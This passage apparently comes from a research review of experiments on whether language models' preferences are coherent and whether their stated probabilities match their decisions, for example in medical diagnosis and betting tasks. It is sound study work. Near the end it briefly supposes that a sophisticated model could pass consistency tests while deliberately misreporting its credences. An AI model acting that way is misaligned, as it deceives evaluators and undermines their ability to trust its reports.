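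### Making one option better

A model that prefers a good generator to a kayak should also prefer an excellent generator to the kayak. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' preferences extend to improved options. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, varying a single feature. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each set of seven had a clear order from worst to best, and 100 of the 146 sets passed.

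The researchers compared every version with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each, reversing the order of the options in half of the trials. For each set and each comparison statement, this gives seven win rates, which should never fall as the option improves. The table shows how many of the 3,000 sequences met this standard.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
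| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Coherence didn't increase steadily with size. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60.0 per cent. Reasoning helped most of the models tested both ways, but GLM-4.5 did worse with it.

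When GPT-5.4 compared two versions of the same outcome directly, it chose the better one at least 99 per cent of the time. It therefore prefers an excellent generator to a good one, so if it also prefers the good generator to a kayak and the kayak to the excellent generator, its preferences form a cycle.

However, the scores in the table understate how coherent the models are. A sequence has six steps and fails if the win rate drops at any of them, even from 0.50 to 0.48. If GPT-5.4 without reasoning had the same independent chance of passing each step, its score of 41.3 per cent would correspond to passing about 86 per cent of the steps. For Mini with reasoning, the figure would be 95 per cent. The models' choices also depended on the strength of the option. A regression on the option's strength and the identity of the comparison statement predicted new choices well, and much better than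 the same regression with the strengths shuffled.

The standard can also be too lenient. If a model prefers saving a child to every generator, however good, the generators' win rate is zero throughout and the sequence passes. This leniency may have helped Opus 4.6, whose average win rates were nearly flat. It had the highest score in the table but also the smallest share of sequences with a statistically significant trend.

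Ajayi and colleagues found the most reversals in outcomes about religion and personal freedom, and the fewest in outcomes about life and species. They suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training data. But these categories contained only one, three and four sets respectively, too few to support much of an explanation.

### Position and irrelevant options

Buchanan and Foster found that models' choices were much more coherent in a narrower task. Twelve models chose between investments described by an expected return and a standard deviation, and had to answer with a single token, without reasoning first. When one investment had both a higher expected return and a lower standard deviation, the models always favoured it. Their choices were also almost perfectly transitive. For eleven of the models, at least 95 per cent of the triples that could reveal a violation were consistent,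 and four of the models had no violations. The figure for Claude 4.5 Haiku was 85.7 per cent.

The models did worse when the options differed only in their labels. A model offered the same investment as both option A and option B should choose each label half the time, but nine of the twelve put more than 95 per cent of the probability on one label, on average. Buchanan and Foster regard this as harmless because the investor gets the same portfolio either way. Before testing transitivity, they removed the effect by asking each question in both orders and averaging the difference between the two options.

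Mazeika and colleagues had already argued that models express indifference by giving the same letter, "A" or "B", in both orders of the options when the prompt doesn't let them report a tie. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between 3,000 dollars and a car, but it consistently chose the money when the sum was 10,000 dollars and the car when it was 1,000. Treating such answers as ties also made the fitted utilities more accurate.

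This explanation is plausible, but the example doesn't show that the model was indifferent. If it had been, 3,100 dollars should have been enough to make it take the money. The researchers report only the results of cutting the sum to a third and more than tripling it, so the same answers could come from a gap in the model's preferences. The difference matters for measuring credences, because both Ramsey's method and the rain ticket rely on a point of indifference. If the model answered "A" for every sum between 2,000 and 8,000 dollars, we could only place its credence within a wide range.

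Adding a third investment that was worse than both of the others also affected the choice between the original two. If a model chooses the first investment three times as often as the second, this ratio should stay the same when a clearly worse option is added. Economists call this condition the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and every model violated it to some degree. Gemma 4 31B was the least stable, and its average score corresponds to the ratio changing by a factor of about 15.

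The ratio can change without reversing a preference. If a model's odds of choosing one investment over another fall from 150 to 1 to 10 to 1, it still prefers the first. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of the models' preferences is fairly stable but their intensity is not. Savage's theorem uses only the order, so the instability is a greater problem for methods that infer utilities from how often a model makes each choice.

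### Whether output scores are utilities

The formula that turns a model's token scores into probabilities is mathematically identical to a standard random utility model. Buchanan and Foster prove this by writing

$$U_i = x_i + T\varepsilon_i$$

where $x_i$ is the score of token $i$, $T$ is the temperature and $\varepsilon_i$ is independent random noise from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side. If the token with the highest $U_i$ always wins, each token wins with exactly the probability that the model assigns to it. The score plays the part of the utility. In studies of people, economists have to estimate this quantity from choices, but in a model with public weights they can read it directly.

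The proof alone doesn't show that the scores are utilities in any interesting sense, because it applies to anything a language model writes. After "The capital of France is", a model gives "Paris" a higher score than "Lyon", but we wouldn't conclude that it prefers Paris to be the capital. Any set of positive probabilities fits the formula if we take their logarithms as the scores.

Even cyclic choices are consistent with the claim that a model's scores are utilities if we consider each prompt separately. Suppose a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each with a probability of 0.9. At a temperature of 1, the score of the more likely option in each prompt is higher by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. If these scores were utilities of the options, A would be 2.2 above B and B would be 2.2 above C, so A would be 4.4 above C. But in the third prompt, A is 2.2 below C. The claim therefore rules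 out patterns of choice only when we compare different prompts, and Buchanan and Foster accept that this has to be tested.

Their best evidence is that a simple formula accounts for most of the variation in the scores. They assumed that an investment's utility is its expected return minus a penalty for risk:

$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

Here $\mu$ is the expected return, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\beta$ measures aversion to risk. For the seven models with public weights, this formula explained 89 to 98 per cent of the variation in the position-corrected score differences. The estimates of $\beta$ differ between models. With a $\beta$ of about 0.003, Qwen3-8B should prefer a return of 10 per cent with a standard deviation of 30 to a return of 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10. Ministral 3 8B, with a $\beta$ of about 0.011, should prefer the safer investment.

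So the corrected scores behave much like utilities within this task, unlike the raw scores, which also depend on where an option appears and what else is on the menu. The formula can't establish that the scores express a model's preferences, because a model that predicted which investment a cautious adviser would recommend could produce the same scores.

### One ordering or several

The random utility models described so far assume that a language model has one underlying ranking and departs from it at random. Chawla and colleagues tested this assumption on seven language models with public weights. The language models compared 50 jokes by how funny they were, 50 people by who should be sacrificed in a car accident, 50 US cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life. The researchers used four wordings of each question, both orders of the options and random labels.

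The researchers looked for violations of strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses A over B 60 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. In nearly every combination of model and task, the shortfalls were larger than a single ranking with noise would produce. The shortfalls remained significant when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time, so changes in wording and order can't explain them all.

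Chawla and colleagues say that all random utility models satisfy this condition, but Mazeika and colleagues' version doesn't have to. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and the noise has a variance of 0.25 for A and B but 25 for C. The model then chooses A over B 92 per cent of the time and B over C 58 per cent, but A over C only 65 per cent. One ranking with unequal noise can therefore violate the condition, but it can't produce a cycle in which each option is chosen over the next more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues give one example of such a cycle, in which GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

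Their own explanation is that a model draws on several rankings, each of them coherent. Suppose it is equally likely to follow any of three rankings, listed from best to worst: A, B, C; B, C, A; or C, A, B. It will then choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Voters split evenly among these rankings would produce the same cycle in pairwise majority votes.

A statistical model with up to five rankings usually predicted held-out choices as well as or better than one with a single ranking. The number of rankings needed varied widely. On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B needed one and DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five, although the method is unreliable at the upper limit. The researchers acknowledge that noise correlated between comparisons could look like several rankings, and that they have no independent evidence that the rankings exist.

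Questions with correct answers also produced several rankings. On a question about the populations of US cities, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest, third in two of its rankings and 41st in the main one. The model's values can't explain this difference, since population is a matter of fact. If a model's factual estimates can vary between answers, its choices between bets might vary because its credences vary, its utilities vary, or both.

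### Prices that don't add up

Some methods require the sizes of differences in utility to be consistent, as well as the ranking. Ramsey's formula, for example, divides one difference by another. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested this kind of consistency with dollar valuations of flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Each prompt described a user's preferences, so the answers are judgements about that user's values, not the model's own.

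Some questions were about the most that the user would pay for an item. Others were about two items with prices, and how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them. Suppose a model's answers to the first kind of question are that the user would pay up to 200 dollars for a room priced at 150, and up to 260 for one priced at 180. The first room is then worth 50 dollars more to the user than its price, and the second 80 dollars more, so the second price would have to rise by 30 dollars to make the user indifferent. An answer of 60 dollars to the second kind of question would be inconsistent with the model's earlier answers.

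The researchers asked each question 15 times and compared the averages, which removes much of the random variation. They then looked for the utilities that came closest to reproducing all the answers. None of the six models, which included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, gave answers that a single set of utilities could fully explain. The typical remaining error was 2 to 6 per cent of the price for flights and apartments, but 19 to 45 per cent for hotels. In 2 to 13 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model, the answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured different options.

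Qwen 3.6 27B failed the statistical test in only four of nine groups of questions, while the other models failed it in all nine. But it had the largest error for hotels, so it probably passed more often because its answers were noisier.

Errors of this kind carry over into credences. If a model valued a gamble between outcomes worth 100 and 0 at 50 under one form of question and at 70 under another, Ramsey's formula would give credences of 0.5 and 0.7. Averaging them would give 0.6, but we would have no reason to think this was the model's real credence.

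### Expected utility with and without reasoning

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested language models against the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which covers lotteries with known chances: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Independence, the counterpart of Savage's sure-thing principle, says that an agent that prefers one lottery to another should still prefer it after we mix both with a third lottery in the same proportion. Across several model families, models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't.

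The researchers studied Qwen3-4B most closely. With reasoning enabled, it almost always chose the option with the higher expected payoff, switching sharply from a sure sum to a gamble when the gamble's expected payoff became higher. It treated a stated probability of 0.3 as 0.3, whereas people often overweight small probabilities.

Such behaviour may show only that the model can calculate expected values. It often does so in its written reasoning, and a model that chooses this way will satisfy independence whenever the prompt supplies the numbers. The preferences could still be real, since a person could also adopt expected payoff as a rule for choosing. But the probabilities come from the prompt, so we can't infer from these choices what the model believes when nobody tells it the chances.

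When the researchers withheld the chances, the model looked less like an expected-utility maximiser. Offered a choice between a 50 per cent chance and an unknown chance of winning the same prize, it strongly favoured the known chance. A single choice like this is compatible with Savage's axioms, because the model may think the unknown chance is below 50 per cent. In a two-colour version of Ellsberg's problem, the unknown chance comes from an urn of red and black balls. But if the model preferred the known chance whichever colour won, Savage's method would give it a credence below 0.5 in each colour, even though one of them must be drawn.

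Reasoning didn't remove other oddities. Qwen3-4B required less compensation for longer delays, and it set lower prices for selling an object than for buying it. Its attitude to risk also depended on the role the prompt gave it. When told to imagine feeling afraid, it almost never gambled, even at favourable odds.

### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers removed before measuring coherence. Mazeika and colleagues averaged choices over the two orders of the options, so a model that always answered "A" was treated as indifferent, and the effect of position could never count as incoherence. This is reasonable if the aim is to find an underlying ranking, but the low rate of cycles then describes the averaged choices and not the answer a user gets by asking once, which may depend on the order.

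Ajayi and colleagues also averaged over the order, so averaging can't explain why they found so much more incoherence. The difference in options probably explains more. Three outcomes drawn at random from a list that includes parrots, tax policies and asteroid impacts will usually be far apart in value, so a model needs little consistency to avoid a cycle among them. Seven versions of the same outcome are close together in value, so small fluctuations can put them in the wrong order.

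The studies' criteria also differ. Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the fitted utilities predicted which of two outcomes a model would usually choose. If a model chose the parrot 95 per cent of the time and the utilities predicted 55 per cent, the prediction counted as correct. Chawla and colleagues tested the percentages themselves, which can reveal smaller departures from a single ranking.

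A good fit is also weaker evidence of coherence when the test uses the same options as the fitting. The fitted model had an average and a variance for each of the 500 outcomes, 1,000 numbers in all, and the researchers tested it on other pairs of the same outcomes. That rules out mere memorisation of the answers, but it doesn't show how the language model would rank an outcome that wasn't on the list. Improving an option step by step tests this more directly, because we know in advance where each new version should rank.

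Buchanan and Foster gave their models the easiest task, since every investment had only two numerical features. A model can rank such options consistently with a simple rule, even without reasoning. There is no comparable rule for weighing options as different as religious freedom and a kayak. A model can therefore be coherent about investments but incoherent about much else, so Buchanan and Foster's results are compatible with those of Ajayi and colleagues.

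### The axioms that credences depend on

Of Savage's requirements, transitivity is the one that the evidence best supports language models meeting. Large models come close to satisfying it when the options are simple or far apart in value, and fall short when the options are close in value or hard to compare. Occasional cycles among near-ties need not prevent us from deriving approximate credences, because they mostly make the credences less precise. Cycles among options that the model clearly distinguishes would be worse, including those in which it ranks an improved option below the original.

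An assumption more basic than P1 is that two descriptions of the same act must have the same place in the ranking. Models violate this when their choice depends on an option's position or on the form of the question. Experimenters can deal with position by presenting the options in both orders, since there is no reason to favour either order. Different forms of question are not symmetric in this way, so when a direct comparison favours one hotel room and separate valuations favour another, the experimenter has to decide which result expresses the model's preference.

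P2 and P4 are the axioms that do most to turn preferences into credences. P2 makes the ranking of events behave like a ranking of probabilities, and P4 makes it independent of the prize. The experiments have tested these axioms much less than transitivity. Tak and colleagues used stated chances in their independence tests, but their results from bets with unknown chances suggest a violation of P2. They also varied the size of the prize in those bets. When they altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity to simulate sadness, the model favoured the known chance less strongly, especially for large prizes. P4 would fail if a larger prize actually reversed the preference.

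Jeffrey and Bolker's crucial axioms are averaging and impartiality. The election lotteries come closest to testing averaging, but the result is hard to interpret because their probabilities are unidentified. None of these experiments tests impartiality.

Evidence that a model's preferences are transitive doesn't show that they satisfy Savage's sure-thing principle (P2) or fix its degrees of belief. Imagine an agent that ranks bets only by the largest prize they might pay. Its preferences are complete and transitive. It prefers a bet that pays 10 dollars if it rains to one that pays nothing. If both bets also pay 10 dollars in dry weather, it is indifferent between them, which violates P2. It is also indifferent between 10 dollars if it rains and 10 dollars whatever the weather, so its choices don't fix any credence in rain.

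## Testing reported probabilities against decisions

Deriving a language model's credences from its preferences requires a larger and more coherent preference ordering than anyone has yet found in a model. Several researchers have tried an easier test, in which they ask a model for a probability, ask it separately for a decision that should depend on that probability, and check whether the two answers fit. If a model puts the chance of heart disease at 5 per cent and diagnoses it anyway, either it is very averse to missing a case or its decision isn't based on the probability it reported. Savage suspected that people's answers to direct questions about probability might be mere talk, and this test is a way to find out whether the same is true of a model's answers.

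In *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, Bryan Wilder connects this work, some of it his own, to Savage's theorem. He warns that any behaviour fits some sufficiently bizarre combination of beliefs and preferences. A useful test must therefore first limit the combinations it allows.

### A near-rational agent

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, set these limits by defining an agent that is roughly rational. The agent sees some evidence $x$ about a patient and chooses an action $a$, such as diagnosing a disease. The state $\theta$ is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise. Write $u(a,\theta)$ for the utility of an action in a given state, and $EU_a(x)$ for its expected utility under the agent's credences after seeing the evidence. Instead of always taking the action with the highest expected utility, the near-rational agent takes each action with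 some probability $q_a$, and these probabilities maximise

$$\sum_a q_a\,EU_a(x) - C(q)$$

The penalty $C$ can stop the agent from always taking the best action. It must be strictly convex, which means that a blend of two different sets of choice probabilities always has a lower penalty than the average of their penalties, weighted the same way. One common penalty gives the same formula that turns a language model's scores into token probabilities, with expected utilities in place of scores. Another describes an agent that departs from a default policy only if it expects to gain enough. The definition also covers random utility models.

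The researchers don't need to know the agent's utilities or its penalty. Their definition is more permissive than Savage's theory because it allows utility to depend on the state, so a correct diagnosis can be worth more when the patient is ill than when healthy. But it doesn't allow utility to depend on the evidence.

Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease in a 60-year-old with an abnormal heart trace. We want to infer that it assigns the disease a high probability. But if utility could depend on the evidence, we could equally say that the model prefers to diagnose heart disease in 60-year-olds with abnormal traces and has no credence about whether they have it. More generally, we could assign a utility of 1 to whatever the model does in response to each piece of evidence, and 0 to everything else. Any pattern of decisions would then maximise expected utility, whatever credences we attributed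 to the model, so no model could fail the test.

### What the decision adds to the report

If a model's reported probability is its credence, the report should contain all the information about the disease that affects the model's decision. Two patients with the same report then have the same expected utility for each action, and so the same choice probabilities. If only one of them gets the diagnosis, that is due to chance and not to which of them is ill. Once we know the report, the decision should therefore give us no further information about whether the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues call a report with this property a sufficient statistic.

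Suppose a model reports a probability of 0.3 for each of 100 patients, of whom 30 have the disease. It diagnoses 40 of them.

| | Diagnosed | Not diagnosed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 40 | 60 |
| Number ill, if the report is sufficient | 12 (30%) | 18 (30%) |
| Number ill, if it isn't | 24 (60%) | 6 (10%) |

In the last row, the model distinguishes between patients to whom it gave the same number, and it is usually right, so it must have responded to something in the evidence that the report left out. The test doesn't require accurate reports. If 50 of the patients were ill, a report of 0.3 would be too low, but the report would still pass if half of each group were ill.

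A model can fail the test even if it believes no more than it reports. Suppose its credence really is 0.3 for every patient, but it diagnoses children more readily because it thinks a missed disease is worse for them. If the disease is also more common among the children in this group, and the model doesn't realise this, its diagnoses will carry information about who is ill. The model will then fail because its utilities depend on the evidence, which the definition does not allow. As Yamin and colleagues acknowledge, nobody could distinguish this model from one that believed the disease was more common among these children.

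### Whether decisions follow the report

A model that chose both its reports and its actions at random would pass the sufficiency test, because neither would depend on the patients. So Yamin and colleagues also test whether the model's decisions shift in a consistent direction as its reported probabilities rise.

The test is simple when there are only two actions. Suppose a model diagnoses 10 per cent of patients when it reports a 0.1 probability of disease, 50 per cent when it reports 0.4 and 30 per cent when it reports 0.8. No utilities explain this pattern, because diagnosing can't become more attractive and then less attractive as the disease becomes more likely.

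With three actions, we also need to know how much the utility of each action depends on whether the disease is present. Write $d_a = u(a,1) - u(a,0)$, and scale these numbers so that the smallest is 0 and the largest is 1. Suppose the scaled values are 1 for diagnosing the disease, 0 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring.

| Report | Diagnose | Defer | Rule out | Average of $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
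| 0.1 | 10% | 20% | 70% | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.8 |

The last column gives the average of $d$, weighted by how often the model takes each action. For a near-rational agent, this average cannot fall as the credence rises. Since the researchers don't know the model's utilities, they look for the values of $d$ that make the smallest rise between neighbouring groups as large as possible. Here that smallest rise is 0.3. A negative result means that the average falls somewhere no matter what the utilities are.

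Because the utilities are unknown, a model that diagnosed fewer patients as its reported probability of disease rose would also pass, as if it preferred to diagnose healthy people. Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model passes both tests, some near-rational agent whose credences equal the reported probabilities would produce the same pattern of reports, actions and outcomes.

### Four medical settings

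The researchers tested GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Two of the four settings used real records on heart disease and diabetes, and the other two used an expert's probability models of fever and crying in young patients. In each setting, the researchers sampled 200 patients and repeated every question five times. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

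All 16 combinations of model and setting failed the sufficiency test. To measure how badly they failed, the researchers predicted who was ill, first from the report alone and then from the report and the action together. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the squared error.

| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
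| GPT-5, high reasoning | 10% | 7% | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22% | −3% | 2% | 0% | 5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15% | 11% | 5% | 30% | 15% |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. That is fair for fever and diabetes, but less so for heart disease, where even the decisions of GPT-5 with high reasoning contained a good deal of information that was missing from its reported probabilities. Adjusting the reported probabilities to match the true frequencies of disease didn't make them contain all the information in the decisions.

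The models did better on monotonicity. In nine combinations, the average of $d$ clearly rose with the reported probability. In six, the results were compatible with no rise between some groups. Only one combination, Llama on fever, clearly violated monotonicity.

A model's reported probabilities can fit its decisions and still violate the laws of probability. If a model thinks a patient is equally likely to smoke or not, and reports a probability of disease of 0.4 for smokers and 0.1 for non-smokers, it should report 0.25 for the patient. The models' answers, including those of models that did well on the decision tests, typically departed from this rule much more than a simple statistical predictor's did.

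### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) ask a model about each case in 16 ways and look for a single hidden number that accounts for all the answers, rather than taking any one answer as the model's belief.

The test used 500 cases in each of three domains. Nine models judged whether patients had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment would produce the higher average. Three of the 16 questions asked how likely something was, as a number, as a range or in words. The other 13 asked for decisions, such as whether to screen the patient.

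Call the hidden number $z$, between 0 and 1. For each decision $j$, the probability $q_j$ of answering yes depends on it through

$$\ln\frac{q_j}{1-q_j} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

The two constants determine the value of $z$ at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and $\beta_j$ determines how sharply it switches there. If the switching point is 0.2, the model says yes to a case with a $z$ of 0.3 63 per cent of the time when $\beta_j$ is 1, and 94 per cent when it is 5. The researchers estimated these constants from one set of cases. For each new case, they inferred $z$ from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then inferred $z$ from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers.

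They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5. Capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and less capable ones scored much lower. For the best models, inferring $z$ from the reported probability alone preserved more than 90 per cent of the improvement over guessing achieved by using all the other answers.

Some agreement is expected because any system that responds to a patient's age and medical history will answer related questions in related ways. The hidden number might only measure how worrying a patient's profile looks. But adding a second hidden number didn't improve the predictions. For the most capable models, the predictions also stayed accurate for domains and ways of posing the decision that the researchers hadn't used to estimate the constants.

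Decisions with stated payoffs provide a further check. In one version, the prompt tells the model to screen the patient if the probability of kidney disease is at least 20 per cent. In another, failing to screen an ill patient costs four times as much as screening a healthy one. In the third, the model can accept a bet that gains 4 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 point otherwise. An agent that maximises expected points accepts the bet when its credence is above 0.2, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1, and the costs in the second version give the same threshold. The strongest model shown, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to switching at the stated threshold in all three versions. Reported probabilities that measured only worry wouldn't explain this result.

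In weaker models, the switching point depended on the prompt's wording. These models often took an action only at a higher $z$ when the prompt called it a bet. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain this. They suggest that weaker models also have degrees of belief, but don't hold them directly as probabilities.

The researchers also tested how much a model's belief depends on the reasoning it has already written. For 30 cases in each domain, they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate passages of reasoning about each case, then asked for a probability five times after each passage. Differences between the passages accounted for about half of the variation in the reported probabilities for the same case. Answers that followed the same passage also generally predicted one another better than answers that followed different passages. A credence inferred this way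 therefore belongs partly to the particular instance as well as to the model.

Differences in credence between instances of the same model may explain some of the failures in the medical settings. Yamin and colleagues collected reports and decisions in separate conversations so that neither would influence the other. If one instance reports 0.2 and another reasons its way to 0.4 before deciding, the decision can carry information that the report lacks, even though each instance acts on its own credence. Smolin and Wilder inferred $z$ from all 16 answers, which averages out much of this variation, and found that capable models' decisions then added little information about the truth.

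### Bets against stated confidence

An earlier study found much less agreement. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then gave each model 100 dollars of imaginary money and the market's current probability, and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. If a model's probability for an event is 70 per cent and the market's is 50, the model should bet on the event.

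Each model bet on the side favoured by its stated confidence at most 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models bet against their stated confidence more often than not. Misunderstanding of betting doesn't explain this, because six of the seven models always bet on the right side when the event was a fair coin toss and the market gave heads a probability of 25 or 75 per cent. The bets weren't random either, since each model mostly chose the same side whether it was prompted to maximise its expected winnings or the expected logarithm of those winnings.

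The models stated their confidence without seeing the market's probability, so seeing it might have changed their confidence. A model whose confidence fell from 70 to 55 per cent after seeing a market probability of 50 per cent should bet less, but on the same side. The change could explain a bet on the other side only if the model's confidence fell below 50 per cent, and the market's probability gives no reason for it to fall that far.

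Pal and colleagues also let models search for the answer to a trivia question if they were unsure, and separately told models that their answers were wrong. The models searched more, and gave up their answers more, when their confidence was low, but the difference was often small. Well-calibrated models were hardly more consistent than others across the three experiments. The researchers think their methods may have failed to capture the confidence that guides the models' actions, but also that the models may have no fixed confidence.

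The better results in Smolin and Wilder's study are partly due to newer models, but the two studies also measured different things. Concordance depends on whether a model orders cases correctly. A model that accepted bets only when its credence was above 0.6, although the odds made them worthwhile above 0.33, could have perfect concordance and still turn down many bets that were worthwhile by its own reported credences. Comparing each decision with the market's probability would reveal this mistake. The mistake matters for deriving credences because Ramsey's and Savage's methods rely on where an agent switches between options as well as on the order of its preferences.

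### Inferring what errors cost

The prompts in these betting experiments specified what the models should maximise. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues stated no payoffs and inferred which ones would best explain the models' decisions. They used the same four models and medical settings as in their other study.

They assumed that a model incurs one cost, $c_{FP}$, for diagnosing a healthy patient, another, $c_{FN}$, for ruling out disease in an ill patient, and a third for deferring. Without the option to defer, a model with a credence $p$ in disease should diagnose when $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$ is less than $p\,c_{FN}$. If it starts to diagnose when its reported probability reaches 0.2, $c_{FN}$ must be four times $c_{FP}$. The decisions determine only such ratios, because doubling both the costs and the scale of the noise in the model's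 choices would leave its behaviour unchanged.

The costs that best fit each model's decisions, together with its reported probabilities, matched 82 per cent of decisions for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, 75 per cent for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 73 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 61 per cent for Llama. The costs the models stated when asked were a much worse guide, matching only 24 to 58 per cent of the decisions.

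These inferences assume that the model's reported probabilities match its credences. If its credence were always twice the probability it reported, it would start to diagnose at a credence of 0.4, and a missed case would be only 1.5 times as bad for it as a false alarm. Yamin and colleagues found that adding random errors to the reports barely changed their estimates of how bad each mistake is for the model. That check doesn't cover a consistent distortion, such as reporting half of every credence, because its errors would not cancel out as random ones largely do.

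Another result makes it harder to separate credences from utilities. When the prompt included the probability that the model had reported earlier, its decisions fitted the best estimate of its utilities more closely, and for GPT-5 with high reasoning they fitted perfectly. But the estimated utilities also changed, with the models deferring less, as though deferring had become less desirable. If supplying a probability changes the apparent utilities as well as the credence, we can't assume that utilities measured with one prompt will explain decisions made with another.

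### Borrowed payoffs

When a prompt sets the payoffs, the preferences in the experiment come from the experimenter. Savage's derivation uses the agent's own preferences, but a model that screens patients because the prompt sets a higher penalty for missed cases may have no preference of its own about them. Such an experiment can show that the model applies a probability to a goal it was given, but not that it has the preferences a representation theorem requires.

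The experiment also tests two things together, whether a model follows the payoffs it is given and whether the probability it reports is its credence. If a model reports 0.3 but declines a bet that is favourable at any credence above 0.2, the report may not be its credence. The model may also have ignored the payoffs, or adopted them and miscalculated.

Models may ignore the payoffs when they make decisions. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on difficult questions that they could answer or abstain from. A correct answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned nothing, and the penalty for a wrong answer varied from 0.1 to 100 points. With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least 10/11, or about 91 per cent. The models almost always answered anyway. On the hardest set of questions, GPT-5-nano's average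 stated confidence was about 51 per cent when the penalty was 10 or more, but its decisions were consistent with the threshold for each penalty only 19 per cent of the time.

Raising the penalty didn't change the models' stated confidence, and telling them to use that confidence when deciding made almost no difference. Scores improved greatly when the researchers applied the rule for the models, using the same confidence reports. The reports therefore contained useful information that the models didn't use in their decisions. In the medical settings, by contrast, the models' decisions reflected information missing from their reports. The models may have had the confidence they reported but given the penalty no weight, just as the prizes in Zhou and Ackerman's experiments didn't affect the quality of models' writing. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models have a strong disposition to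 answer questions.

When Yamin and colleagues told models the penalty for each kind of error, the penalties implied by the models' decisions usually moved towards the stated ones, but often fell short or overshot. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, a quarter of the implied penalties moved in the wrong direction.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, try to separate the sources of error by using problems with a known correct probability. Suppose the correct probability of disease is 0.3, a missed case loses 4 points and a false alarm loses 1. The expected loss is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 with screening and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 without it, so the model should screen. If it reports 0.1 and doesn't screen, its decision is correct given its report, and the extra expected loss of 0.5 is due to the report. If it reports 0.1 and screens, it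 has made the right decision despite its report, perhaps because it used a different probability when deciding.

A mismatch could still come from misreporting the probability or from using the payoffs poorly, so Sun and colleagues also gave GPT-5.5 the probability and asked only for the decision. With reasoning enabled, it reliably chose the best action, so its mismatches in the main experiment probably arose because the probability it reported wasn't the one it acted on. Without reasoning, it chose the action that the supplied probability favoured only 87 to 90 per cent of the time, so some of its errors came from misapplying the payoffs.

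The same researchers found that training models only to make better decisions improved their decisions without a matching improvement in their reported probabilities. A model can apparently learn which action to take without learning to state a probability that would justify it. Good decisions under stated payoffs are therefore not enough to show that the reported probability guides them.

### Why many credence functions pass

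A model could pass both of Yamin and colleagues' tests and still have credences that differ from the probabilities it reports. For example, its credence in disease could always be the square of the probability it reports.

| | If the reports are the credences | If the credences are their squares |
|---|---|---|
| Credence for a patient with a report of 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Credence for a patient with a report of 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
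| Credence at which the model starts to diagnose | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Cost of a missed case, relative to a false alarm | 4 | 24 |

Squaring keeps the patients in the same order and gives different credences to patients with different reports. The sufficiency test depends only on which patients share a report, and when there are two states, the monotonicity test depends only on the order of the reports. Both columns therefore pass or fail together, as would any other rescaling that preserves the order. Yamin and colleagues accept that passing is closer to failing to disprove a report than to confirming it, and that a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass while deliberately misreporting. Smolin and Wilder don't settle the matter either, because they choose the scale of their hidden number so that the reported probability equals it on average.

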